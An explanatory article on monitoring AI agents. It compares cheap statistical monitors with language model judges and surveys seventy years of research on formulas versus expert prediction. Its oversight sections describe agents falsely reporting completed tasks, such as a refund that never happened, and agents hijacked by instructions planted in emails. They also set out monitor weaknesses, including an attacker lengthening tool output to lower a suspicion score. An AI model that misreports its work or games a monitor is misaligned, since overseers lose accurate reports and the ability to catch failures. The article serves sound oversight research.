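# When simple statistical monitors outperform language model judges in AI oversight

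## What are simple statistical monitors and language model judges?

AI oversight means checking an AI system's work for cases in which it failed, misreported what it did or acted against its user. Much of that work now comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a booking system or a mail client. Agents produce far more records than people can read, so a second language model, called a judge, can read each record and give a verdict. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes this as the most common arrangement in deployed systems. A simple statistical monitor uses an older and cheaper method, a formula that counts a few things in the record, multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment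 since Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and the formulas have usually predicted at least as well as experts who had the same information. Researchers began to test directly how far that result applies to language model judges only in the last two years.

### One refund, two monitors

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline's customer service agent that tells a customer about a "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the database has no record of any refund. Advani calls this false success. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive. Airline staff could catch the error by checking the database, but nobody will do that by hand for every conversation, so a monitor has to pick out which ones to check.

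A language model judge reads the conversation and gives a verdict on it. Advani tells the judge that it is evaluating whether a customer service agent completed the user's task, then gives it the transcript, which includes the customer's messages, the agent's replies, the tool calls and their results. The judge must reply with only a true-or-false verdict on whether the agent succeeded and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the verdict is "completed" with confidence 0.9, Advani subtracts the confidence from 1 to get a suspicion score of 0.1, so the conversation ranks among the least suspicious. A verdict of "not completed" with the same confidence would score 0.9.

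Language model judges differ in what they return. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge broadly, as a language model that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context (instructions, criteria, perhaps worked examples) and returns a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), each judge gives a probability for every allowed label, and its confidence is the largest of these. A judge that watches a running system is often called an LLM monitor. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines one as a model plus a prompt. The monitor produces some reasoning and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If the model refuses or ignores the format and so gives no valid score, the score defaults to 5.

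A logistic regression, the standard example of a simple statistical monitor, does no reading in this sense. A program counts features of the transcript and puts the counts into a sum. Here is such a sum for the refund case, with features, weights and counts all invented for illustration:

| Feature | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases that claim completion in the last message | 3 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
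| Tool calls that only look something up | 4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Tool calls that change a record | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Starting value | | | −1.5 |
| **Sum** | | | **+1.7** |

The last step converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)), which here gives about 0.85. The score is high because the agent claimed a lot but made no record-changing calls. With one such call, the sum would have been 0.2 and the score about 0.55. To fit the weights, a computer searches for the values that make the known outcomes of many past transcripts most probable. The weights then stay fixed.

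Both monitors infer from the transcript whether the refund exists, without checking the database, so both can be wrong. A score of 0.85 doesn't automatically mean that 85 in 100 such conversations are false successes. Scores that match actual rates in this way are called calibrated, and calibration needs its own test for either monitor.

### What "simple" can mean

People call a monitor simple if it has few parameters (numbers learned from data), if a person can read its weights, or if it takes little compute to run. The invented formula above meets all three criteria, but real monitors often don't.

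Monitors that count what an agent does are the closest fit to the term "simple statistical monitor". *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes one designed to catch agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in text they read, such as an email. Its ten features include the length of the run, the number of different tools used, how often the agent immediately repeats a call, how many calls have names suggesting a change (send, delete, transfer) and the average length of the text that the tools return. That last feature has the largest weight, which is negative, so longer tool outputs lower the suspicion score. Anyone who reads the weight can see a problem with it, because the attacker writes some of that text and could lower the score by making it longer.

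Word-count models are bigger. They usually rely on TF-IDF, which turns text into numbers by counting words and giving rarer words more weight. Advani's version uses up to 30,000 single words and adjacent pairs. The model's weight for each one can be read on its own, but reading all 30,000 together is harder. In a second test, on agents that operate personal apps, the model used the names of the agent's calls as its "words" to tell false claims of success from honest admissions of failure. Looking at the Gmail outbox had a weight of +1.34 towards a false claim. Reporting completion and then looking up the user's profile had a weight of −4.81, and Advani reads this pattern as an agent that noticed its failure and carried on. A smaller model is not always easier to read. Abbasi and colleagues also trained a small neural network with about 22,000 parameters, fewer than Advani's upper limit, and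 no one could learn much by looking at its weights.

An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, that works on the monitored model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Naagarajan and Streif use a similar method that needs no examples of failure. Just before each step, they record the agent's internal state, a list of 3,584 to 8,192 numbers depending on the model. They compare each number with its average in runs known to have succeeded, express the gap in standard deviations, and combine the gaps into one distance. The run's score is the largest distance at any step. The formula is simple, hardly more complicated than the refund sum, but its inputs mean nothing to a human reader, and it requires access to the inside of the model.

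| Monitor | Parameters | Can a person read it? | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural counts (Abbasi and colleagues) | 10 weights and a starting value | Yes | Runs on ordinary processors |
| Word counts with logistic regression (Advani) | Up to 30,000 weights | One weight at a time | About 1 millisecond per transcript |
| Activation distance (Naagarajan and Streif) | An average and a spread for each of 3,584 to 8,192 numbers | The arithmetic, yes; the inputs, no | No extra model calls |
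| Language model judge (Advani) | 70 billion in one of the judges tested | It can write a rationale, but its weights are unreadable | About 4 seconds per call |

### The expert's place

Research on human experts distinguishes clinical from mechanical prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, separate the facts about a case from the way someone combines them. The facts can be anything from test scores to interview ratings. In clinical prediction, a person combines them by informal thought, sometimes after talking to colleagues. Mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The term "clinical" also applies outside medicine, for example to an admissions officer who weighs up an application by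 feel.

Many writers use "statistical" or "actuarial" as synonyms for "mechanical". Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates Meehl's terms more strictly and reserves "actuarial" for rules based on past rates. An income threshold for a tax credit, for example, is mechanical but uses no statistics. Recht also stresses that Meehl's question covered only problems with a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where the expert and the formula worked from the same information. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

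The refund case fits those limits well because there are two possible answers, the data are text, and both monitors can receive the same transcript. In this analogy, the judge corresponds to the expert and the logistic regression to the formula. The analogy is useful but has some fairly serious gaps.

Unlike a human clinician, a language model judge is a computer program. Grove and Meehl counted computer programs as mechanical if their output was exactly reproducible. Judges come close to that standard. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 calls to each of two judge models, each model reached the same conclusion 97% of the time. A perfectly consistent judge would meet the definition, but it would still resemble a clinician because nobody chose or fitted its weighting of the evidence for the particular question, and nobody can write that weighting down. How much of the research on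 human experts applies to judges therefore depends on why human experts do worse than mechanical methods. A more consistent judge could avoid the problem if the cause is inconsistency, but not if the cause is giving the evidence the wrong weights.

Statistical monitors and judges can also differ in the training they receive. Advani fitted the word-count model on thousands of transcripts with known outcomes, while the judges got instructions but no labelled examples. When a formula outperforms a judge under these conditions, the reason may be the labelled data rather than the formula. Comparisons better show which is responsible if they give the judge some labelled examples, or if they use a formula without failure labels, as Naagarajan and Streif do.

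Statistical monitors and judges may also have different information. In the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the formula never had more data than the expert, and in most it had less. In AI oversight, the statistical monitor can have more information than the judge. Activation probes use internal states that a judge never receives. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, the judge receives the agent's tool calls and their arguments but not what the tools returned, while the word-count model uses all of this information.

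### Recall, false alarms and precision

Most monitors produce a score, and there are several reasonable ways to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alert. Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold so that it catches 80% of the attacks in the training data. Naagarajan and Streif fix the share of good runs they are willing to flag, which is 10% in their main results. Advani starts from how much time reviewers have and flags the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20% of runs.

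Once a threshold is set, two rates describe the monitor's errors. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of LLM monitors, reports the miss rate (1 minus recall) and calls the false positive rate the false alarm rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad case has the higher score in five of the six possible bad–good pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the monitor does no better than guessing. A value clearly below 0.5 means the monitor tends to rank cases backwards.

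None of these numbers tells a reviewer how many of today's alerts are real. Precision does: it is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly bad:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs are bad, and a monitor has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It catches 160 of the 200 bad runs and also flags 490 of the 9,800 good ones. So 160 of its 650 alerts are real, a precision of about 25%. The same monitor would have a precision of 94% on a test set where half the runs are bad.

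Test sets rarely have realistic base rates, which matters when reading published results. In eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. Their own logistic regression on tool and behaviour counts had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At a 2% base rate, its recall of 77% and false positive rate of 19% give a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. A language model judge on the same data did similarly, catching 85% of attacks and flagging 22% of harmless runs, for a precision of 7.3% at the same base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calculates precision the same way for LLM monitors, using the terms sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate).

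When bad cases are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching the remaining bad cases. In the 2% example, increasing recall from 80% to 100% raises precision only to 29%, while lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raises it to 62%. The false positive rate depends on which good cases the monitor is run on. The logistic regression of Abbasi and colleagues flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

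The precision formula also assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when a monitor moves from testing to real use. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a monitor was fitted on and the cases it is later used on, can break that assumption. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of the tools at test time, as if every tool were new. With the threshold unchanged, the false positive rate of their logistic regression rose from 19% to 66%. At a 2% base rate, that limits precision to about 3%, even if the monitor catches every attack. Recht describes a slower shift, in which the population changes and a fitted rule becomes outdated. Technology companies constantly refit their models for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades.

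A language model judge that was not fitted to a particular dataset has no such training cases for new data to drift from, but its error rates still vary with the material it reviews. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, one judge running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 4% of the harmless runs in one benchmark and 31% of those in another, which included the hard negatives. If 2% of runs were harmful, its precision would be 32% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second.

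## What did seventy years of comparisons between formulas and experts find?

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published what Grove and Meehl believe is the earliest comparison of a formula with expert forecasts of behaviour. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees and noted 21 facts about each one, such as the type of crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences. He then counted the facts that experts considered favourable or unfavourable, without weighting them. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Meehl's 1954 book, in passages reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives the results for two of them. Predictions of success on parole based on the count were right 76% of the time, and the psychiatrists did slightly better at 85% and 80%. Predictions of failure based on the count were right 69% of the time, compared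 with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also leave out cases they considered doubtful, while Burgess's method had to be applied to everyone.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its original analysis had inflated the test statistics. In 1954, Meehl still thought a sweeping generalisation premature, as nearly all the studies predicted success in training or school, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

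Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota is typical of this early work. A clerk predicted each student's grades by putting their high school rank and aptitude score into an equation that Sarbin had fitted on an earlier group. Counsellors, most with doctorates, predicted the same grades using those two numbers plus an interview, further test scores, personality and interest inventories, and an eight-page form about the student's life. For women, the correlation between predicted and actual grades (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was .70 for the equation and .69 for the counsellors. For men, it was .45 and .35. Meehl counted both results as ties in his book, but Grove and Meehl later called the men's gap significant. Counting it as a tie seems safer because the sample included only 73 men.

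Meehl also anticipated the objection that the experts in these studies were poor examples of their profession. Many studies gave little information about who the experts were, and only five scored them individually, so a weak average could have hidden some excellent forecasters. Those five suggest that some experts can probably match a formula, but that any advantage over it is small. In one, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins too small to be significant. In another, at Harvard, the equation ranked second of four, with all four correlations in the .60s. An organisation can benefit from experts who match a formula only if it knows in advance who they are, and Meehl pointed out that it would take repeated testing over time to distinguish a good forecaster from a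 lucky one.

### What makes a comparison fair?

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's two main ground rules for these studies. The expert and the formula should have exactly the same data, and the formula should not gain an advantage from chance patterns in the cases used to build it. For a fair test, both must also judge the same cases, and somebody must have checked the outcomes.

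Formulas and experts have to be compared on the same cases, because experts who can skip the hard ones will look better than they are. The comparison also needs a checked outcome, which a 1941 study of electroshock therapy lacked. Psychiatrists forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond, and staff later judged at a meeting how they had responded. Grove and Meehl suspect that this raised the psychiatrists' score. Even so, a 30-item scale placed about 81% of the 343 patients in the correct outcome category, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists.

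A formula can profit from chance because fitting picks the weights that work best on the cases at hand, accidents included. The fewer the cases and the more the predictors, the worse this gets. The cleanest remedy is to test the formula on new cases. Researchers can also fix the weights beforehand, as Burgess did, or estimate how much accuracy the formula will lose. Dawes and colleagues give a simple correction for this loss, where R is the formula's correlation with the outcome, k the number of predictors and n the number of cases:

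corrected R² = (R² − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1))

With 5 predictors and 41 people, an R of .50 falls to .38, but with 1,001 people it stays at .50 after rounding. Some of the formulas in Meehl's 1954 collection had this unfair advantage because researchers fitted and scored them on the same people. Others had a handicap because researchers chose the weights by judgment or other crude methods. Nobody can say exactly how the advantage and the handicap balance out.

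Researchers have broken the rule of equal information more often than any other, usually by giving the expert more. If the expert sees everything the formula uses, plus an interview, and still does worse, a lack of information can't explain the loss. If the expert does better, the cause could be better judgment or just the interview. Dawes and colleagues discuss a 1989 study of this kind, in which a hospital specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had taken each patient's history and examined them, and the scoring system didn't have those findings. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed clinicians at predicting which intensive care patients would leave hospital alive. Dawes and colleagues report that the formula won uniformly when both sides had identical data, but the counts of ties in other reviews don't support a claim that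 strong.

Jack Sawyer's 1966 review in *Psychological Bulletin* made the question of information easier to handle by separating how people collect data from how they combine it. Either step can rely on judgment or follow a fixed procedure, which gives four arrangements:

| | Combined by judgment | Combined by formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Collected by judgment** | A psychiatrist examines a patient and gives a prognosis | The electroshock scale adds up 30 ratings, some highly interpretive, from an examination and social history |
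| **Collected by fixed procedure** | A counsellor looks at test scores and predicts grades | Sarbin's equation uses class rank and a test score |

Moving from the left column to the right usually improves accuracy. The electroshock scale is a good example because its inputs were the kind of impressions that psychiatrists formed every day, including whether a patient's character was "oral" or "anal" in Freud's sense. People can therefore observe well and still lose accuracy when they combine their observations.

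### The Pennsylvania parole study

Dawes and colleagues open their chapter with a 1982 study of parole decisions in Pennsylvania by John Carroll and colleagues. Correctional staff made a recommendation, a case analyst added another, an interviewer met the prisoner and made the final recommendation, and the parole board decided. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 final decisions on prisoners interviewed in 1977 and 1978. Interviewers also rated each prisoner, on four- or five-point scales, for prognosis under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault.

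The board granted parole in 84.7% of cases (about 630 people). Within a year, about a quarter of them had failed, for example by committing a crime, absconding or breaking the terms of their parole. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted these outcomes, correlating at most .06 with any of them. A formula that used three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules in the past year) reached .22. Among parolees convicted of a new offence, the rating for assault potential correlated .27 with how serious the offence was, while a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated .45.

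The interviewers did worse despite having more information. They had the background facts too, which their ratings partly reflected, along with a conversation with the prisoner and the reports of two earlier reviewers. They were also doing their real job, so the comparison avoids the objection critics sometimes make that experiments ask experts to do artificial tasks, such as judging strangers from a page of numbers.

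Even the formula had what Dawes and colleagues call very modest predictive power. Its correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in who failed. The correction given above, with three predictors and about 630 people, lowers .22 only to .21, so chance explains little of the correlation. The true figure could be lower if the researchers picked those three facts from a longer list because they worked in this sample. A more serious problem is that outcomes exist only for people who got parole. Most prisoners whom the interviewers considered dangerous stayed in prison, so nobody could check those predictions, which makes the test harder on the interviewers than on the formula. The board refused parole to only about 15% of prisoners, so this may explain some of the gap between them, but probably not all of it.

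### The 136 studies of health and behaviour

By the 1990s, researchers had published enough comparisons to average the results. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that predicted health or human behaviour and reported results for at least one human judgment and one mechanical method. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses to parole violations and business failures. Some judges had no experience of the task, and others were senior medical specialists.

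Grove and Meehl, who summarised the project before its full publication, report that the team excluded comparisons in which the two methods predicted for different people, in which experts could decline to predict but the formula could not, or in which each side had data that the other lacked. The team also had to exclude studies that reported only "no significant difference" without giving the two accuracies, because there was no number to average. This probably removed more ties than wins and so made ties look rarer than they are.

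To compare studies that used different measures, the team put every accuracy on a common scale. It converted a hit rate p to arcsin(√p), and a correlation r to a similar quantity, Fisher's z. The effect for one comparison was the formula's value minus the expert's. For a hit rate of 60% against 50%, that is 0.886 − 0.785, or about 0.1. A correlation of .57 against .50 gives nearly the same difference. Many studies tested several formulas or several groups of experts, so the team took the median difference over all pairs of formula and expert group to keep one unusually good formula from determining a study's result. It counted a study as a clear win for either side only if the difference was at least 0.1.

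On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that favored the formula, 64 near-ties and 8 that favored the expert. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023) describes the same advantage as "small but consistent", with an average effect of 0.12. If that number is on the scale above, it is roughly the difference between getting 50% and 62% of predictions right.

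In almost half the studies, replacing the expert with the formula would have made little difference to accuracy, which is easy to overlook in a summary like "formulas beat experts". Grove and Meehl argue that these near-ties should still count for the formula because it usually costs less. Lower cost is a good reason to use a formula, but it isn't evidence of greater accuracy, and the saving depends on how much an expert's opinion costs and whether the expert is needed for something else.

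Grove and Meehl hoped to find areas in which experts did reliably better, but found none. The eight studies in which experts outperformed the formulas had no obvious feature in common. Some of these results could be due to chance, and in others the experts may have done better because they had more data. Experience and professional training made almost no difference to how experts compared with formulas. The type of formula did matter. Weighted sums did best, and unweighted sums did less well. Formulas in which one fact changes the meaning of another also seemed to have an advantage, but nearly all of that advantage came from one very large study of a personality test.

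Grove and colleagues found that clinical predictions did relatively less well when the data included a clinical interview, even though we would expect an expert to notice things in an interview that a formula misses. The complaint about artificial tasks is fair for some studies. In one that Dawes and colleagues describe, bank loan officers had to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time, against 82% for a statistical method. Far fewer than half of a bank's borrowers normally go bankrupt, so the officers' sense of how rare failure is didn't help them. We can learn little from studies like this about how accurate loan officers are at work. But artificial tasks don't explain the general pattern, because experts also did poorly when they had interviews and when they were doing their ordinary jobs.

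### Mental health, hiring and admissions

An average over 136 very different studies could hide fields where the result does not hold. Two later reviews looked at narrower areas. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) collected 67 studies from 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners overall, and 13% more accurate in the set of 48 effect sizes that met the strictest standards. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula, and how much information the formula and the practitioner each had.

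The other review, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), combined 25 samples from 17 studies of decisions about employees and students. In every comparison, the expert had all the information that the formula used. The review measured accuracy as the correlation between the predictions and later outcomes. It gave two estimates for the formulas. The higher one assumes that an organisation keeps refining the weights as data come in, and the lower one assumes that it fits them once, on one sample, and then uses them on new people.

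| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, weights refined over time | Formula, weights fitted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Promotion and advancement | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, .44 is more than 50% higher than .28. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a moderately selective employer who combines the data by judgment loses about a quarter of the correct hiring decisions that its selection system could have added. Before correction for chance, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, where faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54.

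The last column gives some support to the complaint that researchers fit formulas to their own population. When the weights are fitted only once, formulas lose their advantage for advancement and for academic results other than grades, though experts do not do better than formulas on either. The advantage stays large for job performance. A formula's margin therefore depends partly on whether someone keeps it up to date. Even the lower estimate assumes that the new people come from the same population as the old ones. Kuncel and colleagues reply that jobs change slowly and that the main dimensions of a manager's work have looked much the same for decades. That defence is reasonable in personnel selection, but it would need separate evidence where cases change quickly, as they can when a company replaces the AI agent that a monitor watches.

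Another criticism is that the outcomes studied favor formulas. A grade average depends heavily on earlier grades and test scores, so an equation built from those should predict it well. If this explained the whole result, the formulas' advantage should be largest for grades, but it is larger for job performance, which the studies measured with supervisors' ratings. Results in the mixed academic category, which combines faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and degree completion, fit the criticism better. The two methods practically tie there, although the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. The criticism does limit the conclusion to outcomes that somebody can record and score. The research doesn't show that a formula would be better at deciding what makes a good employee, or at noticing a kind of success that nobody had thought to measure.

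Like the parole researchers, Kuncel and colleagues were missing outcomes, since employers don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed. They lacked the data to correct for this, but they argue that a correction would widen the gap between formulas and experts because it would raise all the correlations. That holds if selection weakened the correlations for formulas and experts to a similar degree. If employers had selected mainly on the expert's opinion, selection would have weakened the expert's correlation more, and a correction could shrink the gap.

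### Reoffending and diagnosis since 2015

The age of the evidence is a reasonable concern. A 2021 survey of reviews by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found the case for structured risk assessment in criminal justice weaker than its reputation. None of the reviews had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used a legal or administrative decision in place of an expert's judgment. A parole board may refuse release for reasons other than risk, such as the gravity of the original crime, so its decision can be a poor forecast even if the board judged the risk well.

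The same research group then ran the missing comparison, registering its methods in advance. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are Risk Assessment Tools More Accurate than Unstructured Judgments...?*, found 31 studies that tested tools directly against unstructured judgments, covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent crime, sexual crime and reoffending of any kind significantly better than the unstructured judgments did. The result held across different populations and settings, and after the team accounted for study quality. This is probably the best recent support for Meehl's conclusion, since it answers the specific complaints made in 2021.

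A tool can be more accurate than unstructured judgment and still be wrong much of the time. According to a summary of the field by Palo Alto University, an average of 41% of the people whom violence risk tools classed as high risk went on to offend violently. This figure is the tools' precision, and it means that most high-risk labels were wrong. Low-risk labels were right 91% of the time. The summary also reports that purely actuarial tools did no better than "structured professional judgment", in which a professional works through a fixed list of risk factors and then makes the final decision. That finding fits poorly with a strict reading of Meehl. A good part of the benefit may come from making experts consider the same relevant facts every time, even if they still combine them in their heads.

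The general result looks least secure in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) covered studies that compared doctors with rules for diagnosing a particular disease, and found that the rules were rarely better. Usually one method cleared more patients but also missed more real cases, which the review attributes mostly to the two methods' different thresholds for diagnosing the disease. A doctor and a rule with different thresholds can be equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones and still have quite different error rates. The review also warns that averages across finance, psychology, education and medicine are hard to apply to any one clinical decision.

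The same warning applies to AI oversight, which none of these reviews covered. A monitor that catches more bad runs than a judge may simply have a lower threshold for flagging runs, so a fair test has to compare the two at the same false positive rate or by AUROC.

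## Why do simple formulas beat the experts who supply their inputs?

In 1972 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn published a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died of it. Pathologists rated each patient's biopsy on nine features they thought mattered, then gave an overall rating of how severe the disease was. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. A formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings did predict survival, though Dawes and colleagues call the relationship modest. The pathologists had evidently seen useful information on the slides but lost it when they formed their overall ratings.

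Dawes thinks this is typical. People, and experts especially, are much better at choosing and recording information than at combining it. An expert might combine evidence poorly by giving it the wrong weights, or by applying sensible weights unevenly from one case to the next.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model, which can separate these faults. A cue is any recorded fact about a case, such as a test score or a number of convictions. Both the outcome and the expert's prediction are related to the cues, and the expert is accurate to the extent that the two relationships match.

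To measure this, a researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One comes as close as possible to the real outcomes. The other comes as close as possible to the expert's predictions, whether or not those were right, and so imitates the expert. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker published the equation that connects them:

accuracy = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

Every term is a correlation:

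| Term | What it correlates | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The expert's predictions and the outcomes | Any of the problems below |
| Re | The best weighted sum of the cues and the outcomes | Cues that are only weakly related to the outcome, or plain luck |
| Rs | The expert's predictions and the weighted sum that imitates them | Lapses and mood, or a way of thinking that no weighted sum can copy |
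| G | The two weighted sums | Wrong weights |
| C | The parts of the outcomes and of the predictions that the weighted sums leave unexplained | It is near 0 unless the expert uses something valid that the sums omit |

Suppose an expert has G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8, Re = 0.7 and C = 0. Their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. A weighted sum that imitates the expert gives the cues the same weights but applies them consistently, so Rs becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The best possible weighted sum would reach 0.70. The expert falls short of that by about 0.20, of which 0.13 comes from inconsistency and 0.07 from wrong weights. To match the weighted sum that imitates them, the expert would need a C of about 0.29, which means knowing a good deal that the weighted sums leave out.

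Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, call Rs consistency, while Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, calls it the judge's linear predictability. Goldberg's term is more exact. An expert who followed a complicated rule without ever wavering would still have an Rs below 1, because a weighted sum can't fully copy the rule. Only repeated judgments of the same case can show how much of the gap between Rs and 1 is noise. The distinction between noise and a complicated rule is important when the judge is a computer program, though fairly minor when the judge is a tired clinician.

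### Replacing clinicians with models of themselves

Goldberg wanted to know whether anyone could improve an expert's predictions without collecting a single outcome. The idea was to fit a weighted sum to the expert's past judgments and then use it instead of the expert, a method now called judgmental bootstrapping. (It has nothing to do with the statistical technique of resampling data, also called bootstrapping.)

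He tested it on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all diagnosed as clearly neurotic or clearly psychotic (out of touch with reality). Each patient had a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile from least to most psychotic. The task was supposed to be hard for a weighted sum because clinicians believed they had to read the profile as a pattern rather than score by score.

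The typical clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, compared with .31 for the typical model of a clinician. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinician they were built to imitate. Models built on a tenth of the profiles and tested on the rest were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons, so the advantage wasn't an accident of fitting.

The gain was only .03, though, and Goldberg's figures for the typical clinician show why. G was .68, Rs was .77, Re was .46 and C was .08. Using the model removed the clinician's lapses but also lost whatever valid pattern-reading the small positive C reflects. Even a perfectly steady clinician with these weights would have stayed at .31, while the best weighted sum reached .46, so wrong weights hurt these clinicians' accuracy much more than lapses did.

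Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than modelling a typical one. The average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already cancelled out most individual lapses, so the model had little noise left to remove. But averaging requires all 29 people to read every profile, and it can't correct a mistake that all of them share.

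### Random and equal weights

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) retracted his first explanation for why models of experts work, writing "I was wrong." He had thought that experts follow sound principles but apply them inconsistently when they are bored or have a headache, while a model applies the same principles every time. If that were the reason, the expert's weights should predict better than weights chosen without any expertise. To test this, he asked a research assistant to pick weights at random, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favor. The assistant built 10,000 such formulas for each data set.

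The table gives the correlations with the true outcome, from the later, fuller version Dawes published in 1979, based on work with Bernard Corrigan. All cues were first put on a common scale, because adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make the grades irrelevant.

| What people predicted | The people | Models of them | Random weights, average | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
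|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, predicted at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

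Random weights did better than the models of people in three rows and worse in two, while equal weights did better in every row. So most of the models' advantage over the people themselves seems to have come from adding up the cues, and rather little from people's views about which cue mattered most. The comparison is weaker in the fourth row, where the admissions committee's .19 is based on only 23 students.

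In three rows, equal weights even outperformed weights that researchers had fitted to real outcomes. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes says they need 15 to 20 cases per cue to reliably do better than equal weights. The grade predictions used 10 cues and only 90 students, or nine per cue.

### Why do the weights matter so little?

Take a single cue that has a correlation r with the outcome, with both on a standard scale. The best prediction multiplies the cue by r. If someone uses r + c instead, the average squared error is

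1 − r² + c²

With r = 0.7, the lowest possible error is 0.51. Getting the weight wrong by 0.1 raises the error to 0.52, and a serious misjudgment of 0.3 raises it to 0.60. Because the penalty grows with the square of the mistake, small mistakes add almost no error. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum.

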